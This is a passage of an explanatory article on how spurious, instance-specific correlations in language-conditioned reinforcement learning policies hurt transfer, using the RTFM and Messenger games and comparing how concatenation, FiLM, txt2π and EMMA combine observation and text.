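# How spurious instance-specific correlations in language-conditioned reinforcement learning policies hurt transfer to unseen environments

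## Reinforcement learning agents that read a description of their environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Some researchers also give the agent a text about its game or task, hoping that it can handle a new game by reading about it. But an agent can win almost every training game and still lose nearly every new one, even when its manual contains all the information it needs. Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one that won 94 per cent of its training games and 0.3 per cent of the unseen ones.

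The agent acts in an environment, which is everything outside it. At each step it receives an observation, such as the contents of a grid of cells, and chooses an action, such as moving one cell to the left. The environment then changes and returns a reward, a number that is high when things go well. One run from a starting position to an ending, for instance a single game, is an episode. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, written π(a | o): the probability of action a given observation o. In most current work the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

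E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues (2019) noted in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* that these agents need millions or billions of interactions to learn and often do poorly on tasks only slightly different from those they trained on. Researchers could overlook this poor transfer for a long time because the standard benchmarks test a policy in exactly the environment where it trained, as Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

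A language-conditioned policy, π(a | o, t), takes a text t as a second input, alongside the observation o. *Conceptual Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Tasks* (Peng, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studies a setting where the text stays fixed during an episode but changes between episodes, and the reward depends on the text. The same move from the same position can therefore win in one episode and lose in the next, and the policy can distinguish the two cases only by using the text.

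### Text that states a goal and text that describes the world

*Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (Nguyen and Lee, 2025) contrasts instructions that state a goal, such as "Go to the door", with descriptions of an environment's dynamics, meaning how the world changes over time and in response to what the agent does. For example, a cargo robot might be told that the floor is slippery, so anything it pushes will slide faster than usual. This description doesn't specify a goal or an action, so the robot still has to work out how to behave.

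Researchers had several reasons to hope that descriptive text would help a policy transfer to new environments. An agent can combine familiar words in new ways, so one that has learned what "ship", "enemy" and "running away from you" mean has the vocabulary for many games it has never played, including games in which a former enemy is now the destination. Text that states a goal offers less of this flexibility. Hanjie and colleagues argue that an instruction such as "move forward five steps" ties language closely to particular actions, so whatever the agent learns about the words probably applies only to the kinds of task it saw in training. Researchers also hoped that agents would learn faster, since an agent that can read that scorpions are fast doesn't have to discover it by trial and error. Descriptive text is also plentiful. Luketina and colleagues point to wikis, manuals and books,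 most of which describe things rather than give instructions.

Some early results were encouraging. According to Luketina and colleagues, Branavan, Silver and Barzilay built an agent that used the manual of the strategy game Civilization II to plan its first few moves. Narasimhan and colleagues later attached short descriptions, such as "an enemy who chases you", to the characters in a simple game, which helped their agent adapt to other games. But in 2019 only a handful of papers dealt with unstructured descriptive text. Since then, researchers have studied the use of such text most closely in two games, RTFM and Messenger, where the text changes from episode to episode.

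### RTFM

*RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) introduced Read to Fight Monsters, a game on a small grid. The agent receives a one-line goal, which names a team to defeat, and a document that lists which monsters belong to which team and which kinds of weapon beat which kinds of monster. An adjective such as "blessed" or "fanatical" marks the kind of weapon, and an element such as "fire" or "poison" marks the kind of monster. The grid holds the target monster, the item that defeats it, and a second monster and item that serve as distractions.

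In the paper's main example the goal is to defeat the Order of the Forest, and the grid holds a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. To win, the agent must:

1. pick out the team in the goal, the Order of the Forest;
2. find that team's members in the document, which are the goblin, the jaguar and the lynx;
3. see which of them is on the grid, and of what element: a fire goblin;
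4. find in the document what beats fire, namely fanatical and shimmering weapons;
5. see which item on the grid fits, the fanatical sword;
6. pick up the sword;
7. attack the goblin.

The agent can carry one item at a time. It loses if it attacks with the hammer, or if it runs into the bat first. It receives a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. The simplest version has a 6×6 grid, monsters that stand still, and documents in which each team has one member and each element has one weakness. The full version has a 10×10 grid, several monsters per team, and monsters that move towards the player 60 per cent of the time. Its sentences come from human-written templates, twelve for goals and ten for each type of statement.

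The agent has to read because the game reassigns teams and weaknesses in every episode. A goblin may be the target in one episode and the distraction in the next. Zhong and colleagues count more than 2 million possible assignments of monsters to teams and of weapon types to elements, and more than 15 billion distinct documents once wording and sentence order vary as well. They divided the assignments into non-overlapping training and evaluation sets, so memorising the training assignments would not help an agent in the evaluation games. *Select-to-Act* (2026) still uses the game as a benchmark for agents that learn with the help of language.

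In RTFM, the cell that holds the goblin contains the word "goblin", the same word that appears in the document. This helps the agent greatly, because it never has to discover what the word refers to.

### Messenger

Hanjie and colleagues designed Messenger to give the agent no help with grounding, which means linking words to the things they refer to. Its observations consist of arbitrary symbols, and nothing in the game links the symbol for the plane with the word "plane" or "aircraft". The agent has to learn the link from reward alone, while also learning to choose good actions.

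The game is simpler than RTFM. On a 10×10 grid, the agent must fetch a message and bring it to a goal while avoiding an enemy. It can move in four directions or stay put. Each entity on the grid has the role of enemy, message or goal. There are twelve entities (bird, dog, fish, scientist, queen, thief, airplane, robot, ship, mage, sword and orb), and each may chase the agent, flee from it or stand still. Fetching the message earns 0.5 and delivering it earns 1. Touching the enemy, or reaching the goal without the message, ends the game with a reward of −1.

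Two games can look the same on the grid and differ only in their manuals, which may say that the dog holds the message in one game and is deadly in the other. The manual has a description for each entity. Paid online workers wrote 5,316 of these descriptions by freely paraphrasing prompts, so the language is close to ordinary English. An airplane may be called a "jet", an "airliner" or a "flying machine", and the agent must not confuse it with the bird, a "winged creature". The descriptions also keep the workers' typing errors, such as "plan" for "plane".

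Messenger has three stages. In stage 1 (S1), three entities stand still two steps from the agent, which starts either with or without the message and only has to touch the correct entity. In stage 2 (S2), the entities move, and the agent must reach the message first and then the goal. Stage 3 (S3) has five entities and six descriptions, one of which is a decoy. It adds enemy duplicates of the message and the goal, which the agent can tell apart from the originals only by their movement. For example, the thief who is approaching may have the message, while the thief who is running away is an enemy.

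An expert human player with the manual won 98 per cent of games in the first two stages and 84 per cent in the third. The player's screen showed abbreviated entity names, so these figures do not reflect the difficulty of grounding.

The division between training and test games is stricter than in RTFM. There are 1,320 ways to give the three roles to three of the twelve entities, and Hanjie and colleagues chose 44 of these assignments for training, 32 for validation and 32 for testing. An entity that is the message or the goal in a test game never had that role in training. For example, a dog that is the message in a test game was only a goal or an enemy in training. They also held back about 1,200 of the descriptions for testing, so the exact wording is new too. In training, the dog, the bird and the fish appear only with one another, as do the mage, the sword and the orb.

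Peng and colleagues call RTFM's test set independent and identically distributed, meaning that training and test games come from the same random process, and Messenger's out-of-distribution, meaning that they do not. RTFM's published lists have nine monsters and three teams, which makes 27 possible monster-team pairings, against more than 2 million complete assignments. An agent almost certainly meets every pairing many times in training, and only the complete assignments are new to it. No monster is consistently friend or foe. In Messenger's training games, certain entities tend to play certain roles, and the test games are designed to break these patterns.

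### Instances and what can be new about them

Peng and colleagues use the word instance for the observation and text that belong to one episode. In these games an instance is thus one particular game, with its layout, its entities, their roles and its manual. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap of a policy π as the difference between its average return on training instances and its average return on unseen ones:

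gap(π) = R(π, training instances) − R(π, unseen instances).

Researchers often compute it from win rates instead, and for the agent in the opening example it is almost 94 percentage points. An agent can have a small gap and still perform poorly. One of the weaker agents that Zhong and colleagues trained on the simplest RTFM won 49 per cent of both its training games and the unseen games on the same size of grid, so its gap was zero. The gap can also mislead when the unseen games are easier or harder than the training games. For these reasons, Kirk and colleagues recommend it only as a supplement to test performance.

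Sample efficiency, or how few steps of experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance, is a separate matter and has plenty of room for improvement. Zhong and colleagues trained their own model for 100 million frames on the simplest version of RTFM alone.

An agent may cope with one kind of novelty in an unseen environment and fail at another. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Guided World Models*, made a variant of Messenger called Messenger-WM to test some of these kinds separately. The easiest test uses three entities that never appeared together in training, but each keeps the role and movement it had there. The middle test uses three entities that did appear together, but gives each a new role, a new movement or both. The hardest test combines a new trio with these new roles and movements.

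| What is new | Example | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Role assignment | The dog, formerly an enemy, now holds the message | Messenger, all stages; the two harder tests of Messenger-WM; in RTFM, new complete assignments of teams and weaknesses |
| Movement | All three entities chase the agent, though every training game had one chasing, one fleeing and one standing still | Messenger, stage 2; the two harder tests of Messenger-WM |
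| Wording | "Scientist" in place of "researcher" | Messenger, all stages; Messenger-WM |
| Company | The dog and the mage meet in one game for the first time | Messenger, all stages; the easiest and hardest tests of Messenger-WM |
| Layout | A policy that trained on a 6×6 grid plays on a 10×10 grid | RTFM |

Apart from the wording and the larger grid, nearly everything new in these games is a recombination of familiar parts. The agent saw every entity and every role in training, but entities now have new roles or appear in new combinations. Zhang and colleagues call such games compositionally novel. Missing information is unlikely to explain a failure on them, because the manual states the new arrangement and the agent had the chance to learn each part in training.

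Peng and colleagues attribute the problem to the joint representation, the internal vectors in which a policy combines observation and text before it chooses an action. They argue that existing methods learn this representation as a simple latent layer fitted to the training instances, and that such a layer inevitably picks up irrelevant information and creates spurious correlations specific to those instances. They conclude that this hurts the policy's performance in unseen environments and makes training less efficient.

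## What counts as a spurious, instance-specific correlation

Peng and colleagues blame poor transfer on spurious correlations that depend on instances, but they do not define the term, and other researchers use it in several ways. Statisticians call a correlation spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from chance or from a third variable that influences both. Machine-learning researchers rarely apply this test. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. In 126 papers, a correlation was considered spurious because it fails on new data, and in 104 because it is irrelevant to the task. Fewer papers gave as the reason that a person would not rely on the correlation, or that it could do harm. Some papers gave more than one reason.

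The reasons for calling a correlation spurious can conflict, since a correlation may have no causal basis and still hold on new data. It is easier to see where they conflict in an example small enough to check by hand.

### A dog and a wizard

Suppose an agent trains equally often on four games. Each contains a dog and a wizard, one of which is the goal and the other the enemy. The agent wins by touching the goal and loses by touching the enemy. The two entities start in different places in each episode.

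| Game | Manual | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The dog is the goal. The wizard is the enemy. | Dog |
| 2 | The wizard is the enemy. The dog is the goal. | Dog |
| 3 | The goal is the dog. The enemy is the wizard. | Dog |
| 4 | Beware! The dog is the enemy. The wizard is the goal. | Wizard |

A policy that always goes to the dog wins the first three of the four training games, or 75 per cent of its training episodes. If the dog is the enemy in every new game, the policy wins none of them. A policy that reads the manual wins every training game and every new one. Nguyen and Lee suspect that policies in Messenger make a similar assumption, that "a dog is always a goal".

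### The definition

A correlation between a feature of the instance and the good action is spurious if it meets two conditions:

1. Across the training instances, the feature helps to predict which action is good.
2. Changing the feature, while keeping roles and rules fixed, would not change which action is good.

Take the feature "the dog is on the left" and the action "go left". Going left is good in half of all training episodes, but in three quarters of those with the dog on the left:

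P(left is good | dog on the left) = 0.75, while P(left is good) = 0.5.

The feature therefore meets condition 1. To check condition 2, we can replace the dog with a fish as the goal and change "dog" to "fish" in the manual. Going left is still good. If the dog instead stays where it is but becomes the enemy, going left is fatal. So the role determines which action is good, and the dog merely tends to have that role in training.

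Condition 2 adapts an idea from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They consider a program f that makes a prediction from an input X, and a property Z that should not affect the prediction. They call f counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

where X(z) is the input as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. Their condition applies to the program's output, whereas condition 2 applies to the correct answer. A policy takes a shortcut when its choice changes with the feature although the good action does not.

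The definition keeps the roles fixed, which is different from keeping the text fixed. If the dog and the wizard swap places while the manual stays the same, the good action changes from left to right. An agent has to recognise the dog to find the sentence about it. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of feature. Some are irrelevant to the answer, such as the director's name when a program judges whether a film review is positive. Others are necessary but not sufficient, such as the word "not", which affects a sentence's meaning but does not determine it without the other words. An agent needs an entity's identity to find its role in the manual, but once the agent knows the role, the identity is irrelevant.

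For the same reason, a feature that predicts nothing by itself may still be necessary. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) illustrates this with reviews in which "isn't" appears equally often in praise and in criticism. The word alone then doesn't predict the verdict, but changing it can reverse the verdict. Likewise, if the dog were the goal in two training games and the enemy in two, its identity alone wouldn't predict its role, but the agent would still need to recognize the dog to use the manual.

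The correlation in the dog and wizard games is instance-specific because it comes from the choice of training games, which Veitch and colleagues call selection, and it needs no hidden cause. Messenger's designers picked 44 of 1,320 assignments for training. In the full list, each entity has each role in exactly 110 assignments (11 × 10 ways to fill the other two roles), so an entity's identity doesn't predict its role. Any link between the dog and a role therefore comes from the training list, not the rules of the game. By contrast, *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) traces spurious correlations in reinforcement learning to an unobserved common cause. For example, a self-driving car meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night because daylight and traffic both follow the daily cycle of sun and human activity. A car that relied on this pattern could fail on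 a night when a special event fills the roads.

### Noise, memorised moves, unlearned words and useful priors

Noise, unlike a spurious correlation, predicts nothing. Hanjie and colleagues tested their model in a version of Messenger with an extra entity in each episode, drawn at random from a set of five. The manual does not mention this entity, and it has no effect on the agent or the reward. The entity may distract a policy without giving it a rule to exploit.

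In a small training set, though, noise easily turns into a spurious correlation. Suppose an irrelevant word appears in each of the four manuals with a probability of one half. It separates game 4 from the others if it appears only in game 4's manual or in every manual except that one, which has a 2 in 16 chance of happening. With 20 such words, the chance that at least one separates game 4 is 1 − (7/8)²⁰, or about 93 per cent. With eight games, it falls to about 15 per cent. This may be why Peng and colleagues treat noise and spurious correlations as one problem, but the difference matters for transfer because changing a useless word hurts a policy that acts on it, not one that has merely stored it.

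A policy can also memorise a sequence of moves, such as "left, left, up". *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues, 2020) compares this with speed-running, where a human player who already knows every hazard in a level races through it with a prepared series of inputs. This works only if the level unfolds the same way each time. Messenger shuffles the starting positions, so a fixed sequence often fails even in a training game, whereas "go to the dog" works wherever the dog starts.

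*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) describes a robot policy that had learned to put a named fruit on a plate. When the experimenters swapped the positions of the fruit and another object but kept the instruction the same, the policy grasped the correct fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes. In the other 15 it reached for the fruit's old position, so it had memorised a place rather than an object and had not even learned the equivalent of "go to the dog".

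An agent that has not learned what "dog" refers to cannot use the manual, so it will do badly on new games even if the training games contain no spurious correlation. If the dog were the goal in half the games, the agent could only guess, and it would win about half of both the training games and the new ones. An agent that relies on a shortcut, by contrast, scores high in training and much lower on new games. Hanjie and colleagues saw this second pattern in a policy that had no words to learn, because it received a list of symbols giving each entity's role instead of the manual. It won 89 per cent of the training games in stage 1 and 18 per cent of the unseen ones. Failure to learn words cannot explain that drop, and Hanjie and colleagues conclude that the policy overfitted to the role assignments in its training games.

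Finally, it can be reasonable to expect the dog to be the goal. If the manual is missing and the dog is the goal in three quarters of all games, going to the dog is the best bet. Such a prior differs from a shortcut in how it responds to evidence. Suppose a manual is right 95 per cent of the time and names the dog as the enemy. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the dog is nevertheless the goal is

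(0.75 × 0.05) / (0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14.

An agent with a useful prior therefore goes to the wizard. In this example it should follow any manual that is right more than 75 per cent of the time. An agent with the shortcut goes to the dog whatever the manual contains.

### Ignoring the text and using it as a game label

A policy that follows the rule "go to the dog" ignores the text and chooses its actions from the observation alone. How much this hurts performance depends on how much the observation reveals about the task. In the dog and wizard games, the loss is 25 percentage points. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) measured the effect on a robot policy by removing its language input. On ten tasks where the scene did not determine the goal, success fell from 95.8 to 9.2 per cent. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark where each scene is enough to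 identify the task, success rose by about 2.7 points.

A policy can also use the text without understanding it. For example, the rule "if the manual contains 'Beware!', go to the wizard; otherwise go to the dog" wins all four training games, just as a policy that understands the manuals would. But the word "Beware!" is itself a spurious feature. It predicts the wizard's role perfectly in training, but adding or deleting it would not change which entity is the goal. The rule loses every new game where the dog is the enemy and the manual lacks that word. Such a policy uses the text as a game label, recognising a training game by its text and repeating what worked there. A neural network might rely on one word for this, or on the whole text of each manual.

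Labels can come from the observation too. Bertran and colleagues note that an agent could recognise a training level because it is the only one with two enemies before the first platform. In the dog and wizard games, where all four grids contain the same entities, only the manual can serve as a label.

There is good evidence that text can work as a task label. *LIBERO* (2023), which introduced a set of robot tasks, compared ordinary task descriptions with strings such as "Task 5" and found no statistically significant difference in how well the robot policy learned. *How to Instruct Your Robot* (2026) describes language in most instruction-following robot policies as primarily a "task identifier".

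Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, ran a more drastic test on text adventures such as Zork I, where the observations and actions are text. They replaced each text with a random vector that depended on its exact wording, so texts that differed by a single word had unrelated vectors. Across 12 games, the agent's average final score was 25 per cent of the maximum with the random vectors and 21 per cent with real text. When they cut each observation to the name of the location, the score fell to 12 per cent. The agent needed to tell situations apart, but it did not need to know what the texts meant. On a new game, Zork III, an agent that used the random vectors did no better than one that started from scratch. For games that an agent plays repeatedly, *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (2022) concludes that meaningless representations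 of text could still be useful when combined with meaningful ones.

The two shortcuts require different tests, although researchers often treat both as a failure to use language. One common test changes the text and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. Suppose the agent is in game 1 but receives the manual from game 4, which makes the wizard the goal. A policy that ignores the text still goes to the dog and fails, but the "Beware!" policy switches to the wizard and passes. To catch the "Beware!" policy, a tester has to change the wording but keep the meaning, for example by deleting "Beware!" from manual 4.

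| Policy | Training games won | New games won (dog always the enemy, no "Beware!") | Switches to the wizard when manual 4 replaces manual 1 (it should) | Switches to the dog when "Beware!" disappears from manual 4 (it should not) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the dog | 75% | 0% | No | No |
| Goes to the wizard only if the manual contains "Beware!" | 100% | 0% | Yes | Yes |
| Reads the manual | 100% | 100% | Yes | No |

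Neither test is enough alone, because a policy that ignores the text passes the rewording test. Robot policies have failed both tests. In the fruit experiment, the experimenters also changed the fruit named in the instruction without changing the scene, and the policy reached for the old fruit in all 10 episodes. *Rephrase Before You Act* (2026) examines what it calls single-edit swings, where two instructions with the same goal differ by one edit but produce significantly different success rates.

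A rewording test has to use words and grammar that the policy already knows. Otherwise, the policy may fail because it doesn't know the language, not because it relies on a shortcut. The effect of unfamiliar language could be large. Joshi and colleagues tested whether a language model could recognise that one sentence does not follow from another when the two share most of their words. The model was right on 93.6 per cent of pairs that resembled its training data, but on 56.2 per cent of pairs with constructions that were rare in training.

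Replacing the text with nonsense reveals less than either test. Without the word "Beware!", the label policy always goes to the dog, and its win rate falls from 100 to 75 per cent. The drop shows that the policy responds to the text, but it doesn't show that the policy understands it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for π0.5, a robot policy. When the instructions were random sentences, its success on one set of tasks fell from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent, so the text did affect its behaviour. But when a valid instruction named a different object in the same scene, the policy still went for the original object in 86.5 per cent of trials. Real policies can thus mix the two patterns, with the scene largely determining the target and unfamiliar text disrupting the action.

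### Harder cases

A spurious correlation may still hold after training. If the dog is the goal in a share q of new games, "go to the dog" wins that share of them, and its generalisation gap is 0.75 − q. The gap is 75 percentage points when q is 0 and zero when q is 0.75. Even when the gap is zero, the correlation is spurious under the definition above, because the dog's identity still has no influence on which action is good. Researchers who call a correlation spurious only when it fails on new data would not call it spurious in that case.

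In a natural example from Bell and Wang, tidal range correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but brightness could predict tidal range reasonably well as long as the moon keeps its orbit. So a spurious correlation harms transfer only if the new instances weaken or reverse it. Messenger's test games are designed to do this. Even where the correlation persists, a policy that relies on it has a win rate 25 points lower than one that reads the text.

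The co-occurrence of words and entities is harder to judge. Hanjie and colleagues call a set of games multi-combination if each entity can appear with every other entity. In such a set, only the plane's symbol is present whenever the manual contains "aircraft", so a program could match the two by counting, without playing. Although counting has nothing to do with reward, this correlation is not spurious, because the grounding it produces is correct and stays correct in new games, where the manual still describes the entities on the grid.

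In single-combination games, the same entities always appear together, so an agent can't match words to symbols by counting how often they co-occur. In the dog and wizard games, for example, the word "dog" appears in all four manuals and both symbols appear on all four grids, so the word could refer to either. If a fifth game paired the dog with a fish, "dog" would occur with the dog's symbol five times and with the wizard's only four. Without such a game, the agent has to learn the match by acting. If the manual names the dog as the goal and the agent touches a symbol and wins, it can infer that the symbol is the dog.

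Messenger's training set includes both kinds. Only 4 of its 44 games are single-combination, and they cover the two trios whose members appear only with one another, which makes the words for these entities the hardest to learn. The agent also sees an average of only two of the six possible role assignments per trio. A low score on these entities could therefore come from poor grounding as well as from a shortcut. Hanjie and colleagues report training win rates separately for the two kinds of game to distinguish grounding that a program can get by counting from grounding that it has to learn by playing.

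In some cases an entity's identity does determine the good action. Hanjie and colleagues added two objects to Messenger that the manual does not describe: a trap, which always takes 1 point from the agent, and gold, which always gives it 1 point. If gold replaces the trap in some cell, stepping there changes from a mistake to a good move, so the correlation between identity and good action does not meet condition 2 and is not spurious. A policy that discarded all information about identity could not tell the trap from the gold.

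## How policies combine observation and text

A neural network consists of layers, each of which takes a vector, or list of numbers, and computes a new one. The layer multiplies the numbers by learned weights, adds the results and usually applies a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Researchers call the layers between input and output latent because nobody specifies what their numbers should represent. Peng and colleagues criticise the "simple latent layer" of earlier methods and cite four examples, including the models that came with RTFM and Messenger.

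These models combine their inputs differently, which affects how easily they can learn shortcuts. A policy can follow a shortcut such as "go to the dog" only if information about the dog's identity passes from its symbol on the grid, through the layers, to the choice of action. Some designs restrict this information much more than others.

### Concatenation

The simplest way to give a network two inputs is to concatenate them, which means writing one vector after the other. Hanjie and colleagues built such a policy, called Mean-Bag of Sentences (Mean-BOS), to compare with their own model. It works as follows:

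1. BERT, a pretrained language model, converts each word of the manual into a vector.
2. The policy forms a weighted average of the word vectors in each sentence, which gives the sentence vectors v₁ to v_m.
3. It averages these into a single vector v̄ for the whole manual.
4. It replaces each symbol on the grid with a learned vector, the symbol's embedding. A convolution, which is a small filter that slides over the grid and combines neighbouring cells, processes the result, and the policy writes it out as one long vector y.
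5. It concatenates y and v̄, and a few more layers compute the probability of each action.

In symbols:

v̄ = (v₁ + … + v_m) / m

y = Flatten(Conv(Emb(o)))

π(a | o, t) = softmax(FFN([y; v̄]))

FFN stands for the last few layers, and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

A symbol's identity can affect the action directly here, because its embedding feeds into y without interacting with the text. If the weights on v̄ are zero, the policy can still choose actions, but it ignores the text. The policy can also use v̄ as a label for the game, since different manuals usually have different averages.

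Using the manual properly is harder, because averaging can erase the link between names and roles. Suppose each sentence vector is the sum of a part for the name and a part for the role. In game 1 of the dog and wizard example, where the dog is the goal, the average is

½ [(dog + goal) + (wizard + enemy)].

In game 4, where the dog is the enemy, it is

½ [(dog + enemy) + (wizard + goal)].

These vectors are identical, so the policy cannot distinguish the two games. It can use the manual only if the vector for "the dog is the goal" is not just the sum of a vector for "dog" and a vector for "goal". This is possible because BERT's word vectors depend on the rest of the sentence. But whenever a new game gives the dog a new role, the policy may then have to interpret a combination it was not trained on.

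Even if v̄ does distinguish the games, the policy still has to combine it with the observation. Let p be +1 if the dog is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. Let r be +1 if the manual makes the dog the goal and −1 if it makes the dog the enemy. Going left is good exactly when p × r = 1. But the layer that receives the concatenated vector begins with a sum:

W[y; v̄] = W₁y + W₂v̄.

The text therefore adds the same amount whatever is on the grid. *Feature-wise transformations* (2018), an article about ways of combining inputs, describes concatenation as equivalent to adding a text-dependent bias. Such a sum cannot solve the dog and wizard games. The score c₁p + c₂r + c₃ would have to be positive in the two cases where left is good and negative in the two where it is bad, but the scores in each pair add up to 2c₃, which cannot be both positive and negative. "Go to the dog", by contrast,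 needs only the score p.

Further layers can compute the product p × r, so Mean-BOS could in principle learn to read the text, but reading takes more than the single step needed for the shortcut.

For RTFM, Zhong and colleagues tested a variant that copies the text vector into every cell of the grid before the convolutions. This puts the text next to each entity, but every cell gets the same copy, so the network still has to match each entity to the part of the text that applies to it.

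### FiLM

FiLM, short for feature-wise linear modulation, lets the text multiply as well as add. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, used it to answer questions about images. It acts on feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record where a feature occurs. One map might have high values wherever there is a dog. For each feature map F_c, the text determines a scale γ_c and a shift β_c:

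FiLM(F_c) = γ_c F_c + β_c.

Here γ is FiLM's scale, not the discount factor. Concatenation amounts to FiLM with every γ_c equal to 1. In the dog and wizard games, scaling a feature of value p by r gives p × r directly, so a single layer can find the good action. *Feature-wise transformations* explains that multiplication is generally good at detecting matches, because two numbers with the same sign have a positive product.

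Perez and colleagues found that their trained network relied heavily on the scales. Many of them were close to zero, which switches off a whole feature map. When they replaced the scales with their averages, so that the question no longer affected them, accuracy fell by 65.4 percentage points. Doing the same to the shifts lowered it by only 1 point. However, a network trained from the start with all scales equal to 1 was only 1.5 points less accurate than the full model. With enough layers and data, addition can therefore do nearly everything that multiplication does, and we can infer little about a deep network from what a single concatenation layer cannot compute.

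A policy that uses FiLM can still rely on an entity's identity. FiLM applies the same scale to a feature map in every cell, so the text can affect the dog without affecting the wizard only if some map responds differently to the two. The features therefore need to encode identity, and they still encode it after the text has modified them. If the scale γ and shift β are the same for every text, FiLM acts as an ordinary layer and the text has no effect on the policy.

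Perez and colleagues contrast FiLM with methods that fuse image and language into a single embedding. Even so, their network partly memorised combinations of shape and colour, learning, for instance, that cubes are not cyan. They trained it on images where cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. When they tested it with the two sets of colours swapped, accuracy fell from 98.3 to 75.6 per cent.

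Adjusting the scales and shifts recovered some of the lost accuracy without retraining. For a question about cyan cubes, the new values were those for cyan spheres plus those for brown cubes minus those for brown spheres. On the one-third of questions where this was possible, accuracy rose from 71.5 to 80.7 per cent. So the part of the network that processes images could already handle some of the new combinations, and it failed partly because the question produced the wrong scales and shifts.

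### txt2π

In RTFM, the agent also has to use what is on the grid to find the relevant part of the document. If it faces a fire goblin, it needs the sentence about what beats fire. Zhong and colleagues therefore designed txt2π, a policy in which text and observation modify each other. Its building block, the FiLM² layer, takes a text vector x and a grid of visual features X:

V_vis = ReLU((1 + γ(x)) · Conv(X) + β(x))

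V_text = ReLU((1 + Γ(X)) · (Wx + b) + B(X))

V = V_vis + V_text

s = MaxPool(V)

The first line is FiLM, in which the text scales and shifts the visual features. In the second, the visual features in each cell scale and shift a copy of the text vector. The layer then adds the two results. MaxPool takes each feature's highest value across the grid, which gives a summary vector s.

The complete model stacks five of these layers. It also uses attention, a weighted average in which the weights depend on how well each item matches a query:

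1. A summary of the goal, such as "Defeat the Order of the Forest", serves as the query over the words of the document. This can pick out the sentence that lists the team's members.
2. The summary s from each layer serves as a new query over the document. Once a layer has registered the fire goblin, the next can give more weight to the weapons that beat fire.
3. Each layer receives the results of both queries, along with the goal and the agent's inventory, as its text vector x.
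4. The last summary s, a vector of 64 numbers, passes through a few more layers that choose the action.

An entity's identity can affect this model's output in several ways. In RTFM, the embeddings of the words "fire" and "goblin" go straight into the goblin's cell. From there, identity can reach V_vis through the convolution and V_text through Γ and B. It can also affect which text the model attends to, because s is a query. The "1 +" in the equations makes it easy for the policy to ignore the text, because the visual features pass through V_vis almost unchanged when γ(x) and β(x) are close to zero. All these routes end in the same 64 numbers, and the design does not separate the effects of an entity's name from the effects of its role.

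Hanjie and colleagues adapted txt2π to Messenger. Messenger's only text is the manual, so they replaced the attention between goal and document with attention within the manual. They also added a memory component, because the current observation in Messenger is not always enough to choose the next action. Their version takes the manual as input in one continuous string, so it has to learn where one description ends and the next begins. This is the agent from the opening example that lost nearly every unseen game.

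### EMMA

Hanjie and colleagues proposed the Entity Mapper with Multi-modal Attention (EMMA), which looks up each entity in the manual separately instead of merging the whole manual with the whole grid.

EMMA first computes two vectors for each sentence z. The key k_z helps to match the sentence to an entity, and the value v_z holds the information to retrieve. Both are weighted averages of BERT's word vectors h₁ to h_n after a learned transformation:

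k_z = Σᵢ αᵢ (W_k hᵢ + b_k), with α = softmax(u_k·h₁, …, u_k·h_n)

v_z = Σᵢ α′ᵢ (W_v hᵢ + b_v), with α′ = softmax(u_v·h₁, …, u_v·h_n)

The vectors u_k and u_v determine which words get the most weight. Without being programmed to do so, the model learned key weights that tended to be higher for words that identify the entity, such as "mage", and value weights that were higher for words that identify its role, such as "enemy".

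The symbol of each entity e then becomes a query q_e. EMMA compares the query with the key of every sentence j and averages the values accordingly:

w_ej = softmax over j of (q_e · k_j / √d)

x_e = Σⱼ w_ej vⱼ

Here d is the length of the vectors, 256 in the experiments. EMMA replaces the symbol's own embedding in the entity's cell with x_e. It stacks the grids from the three most recent steps to capture movement, then passes them through a convolution and a few more layers to choose an action.

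The symbol thus determines which sentence EMMA retrieves, but the layers that choose the action never receive the symbol itself. In the dog and wizard games, suppose that each symbol retrieves exactly the right sentence and that each value contains only a role. The two designs then provide the following inputs:

| Situation | Mean-BOS: grid (left, right) | Mean-BOS: text | EMMA: grid (left, right) | Good action |
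|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, dog on the left | dog, wizard | average of manual 1 | goal, enemy | left |
| Game 1, dog on the right | wizard, dog | average of manual 1 | enemy, goal | right |
| Game 4, dog on the left | dog, wizard | average of manual 4 | enemy, goal | right |
| Game 4, dog on the right | wizard, dog | average of manual 4 | goal, enemy | left |

Mean-BOS can receive four different inputs, and what it learns in game 1 may not apply to game 4. It can represent "go to the dog" using only the grid.

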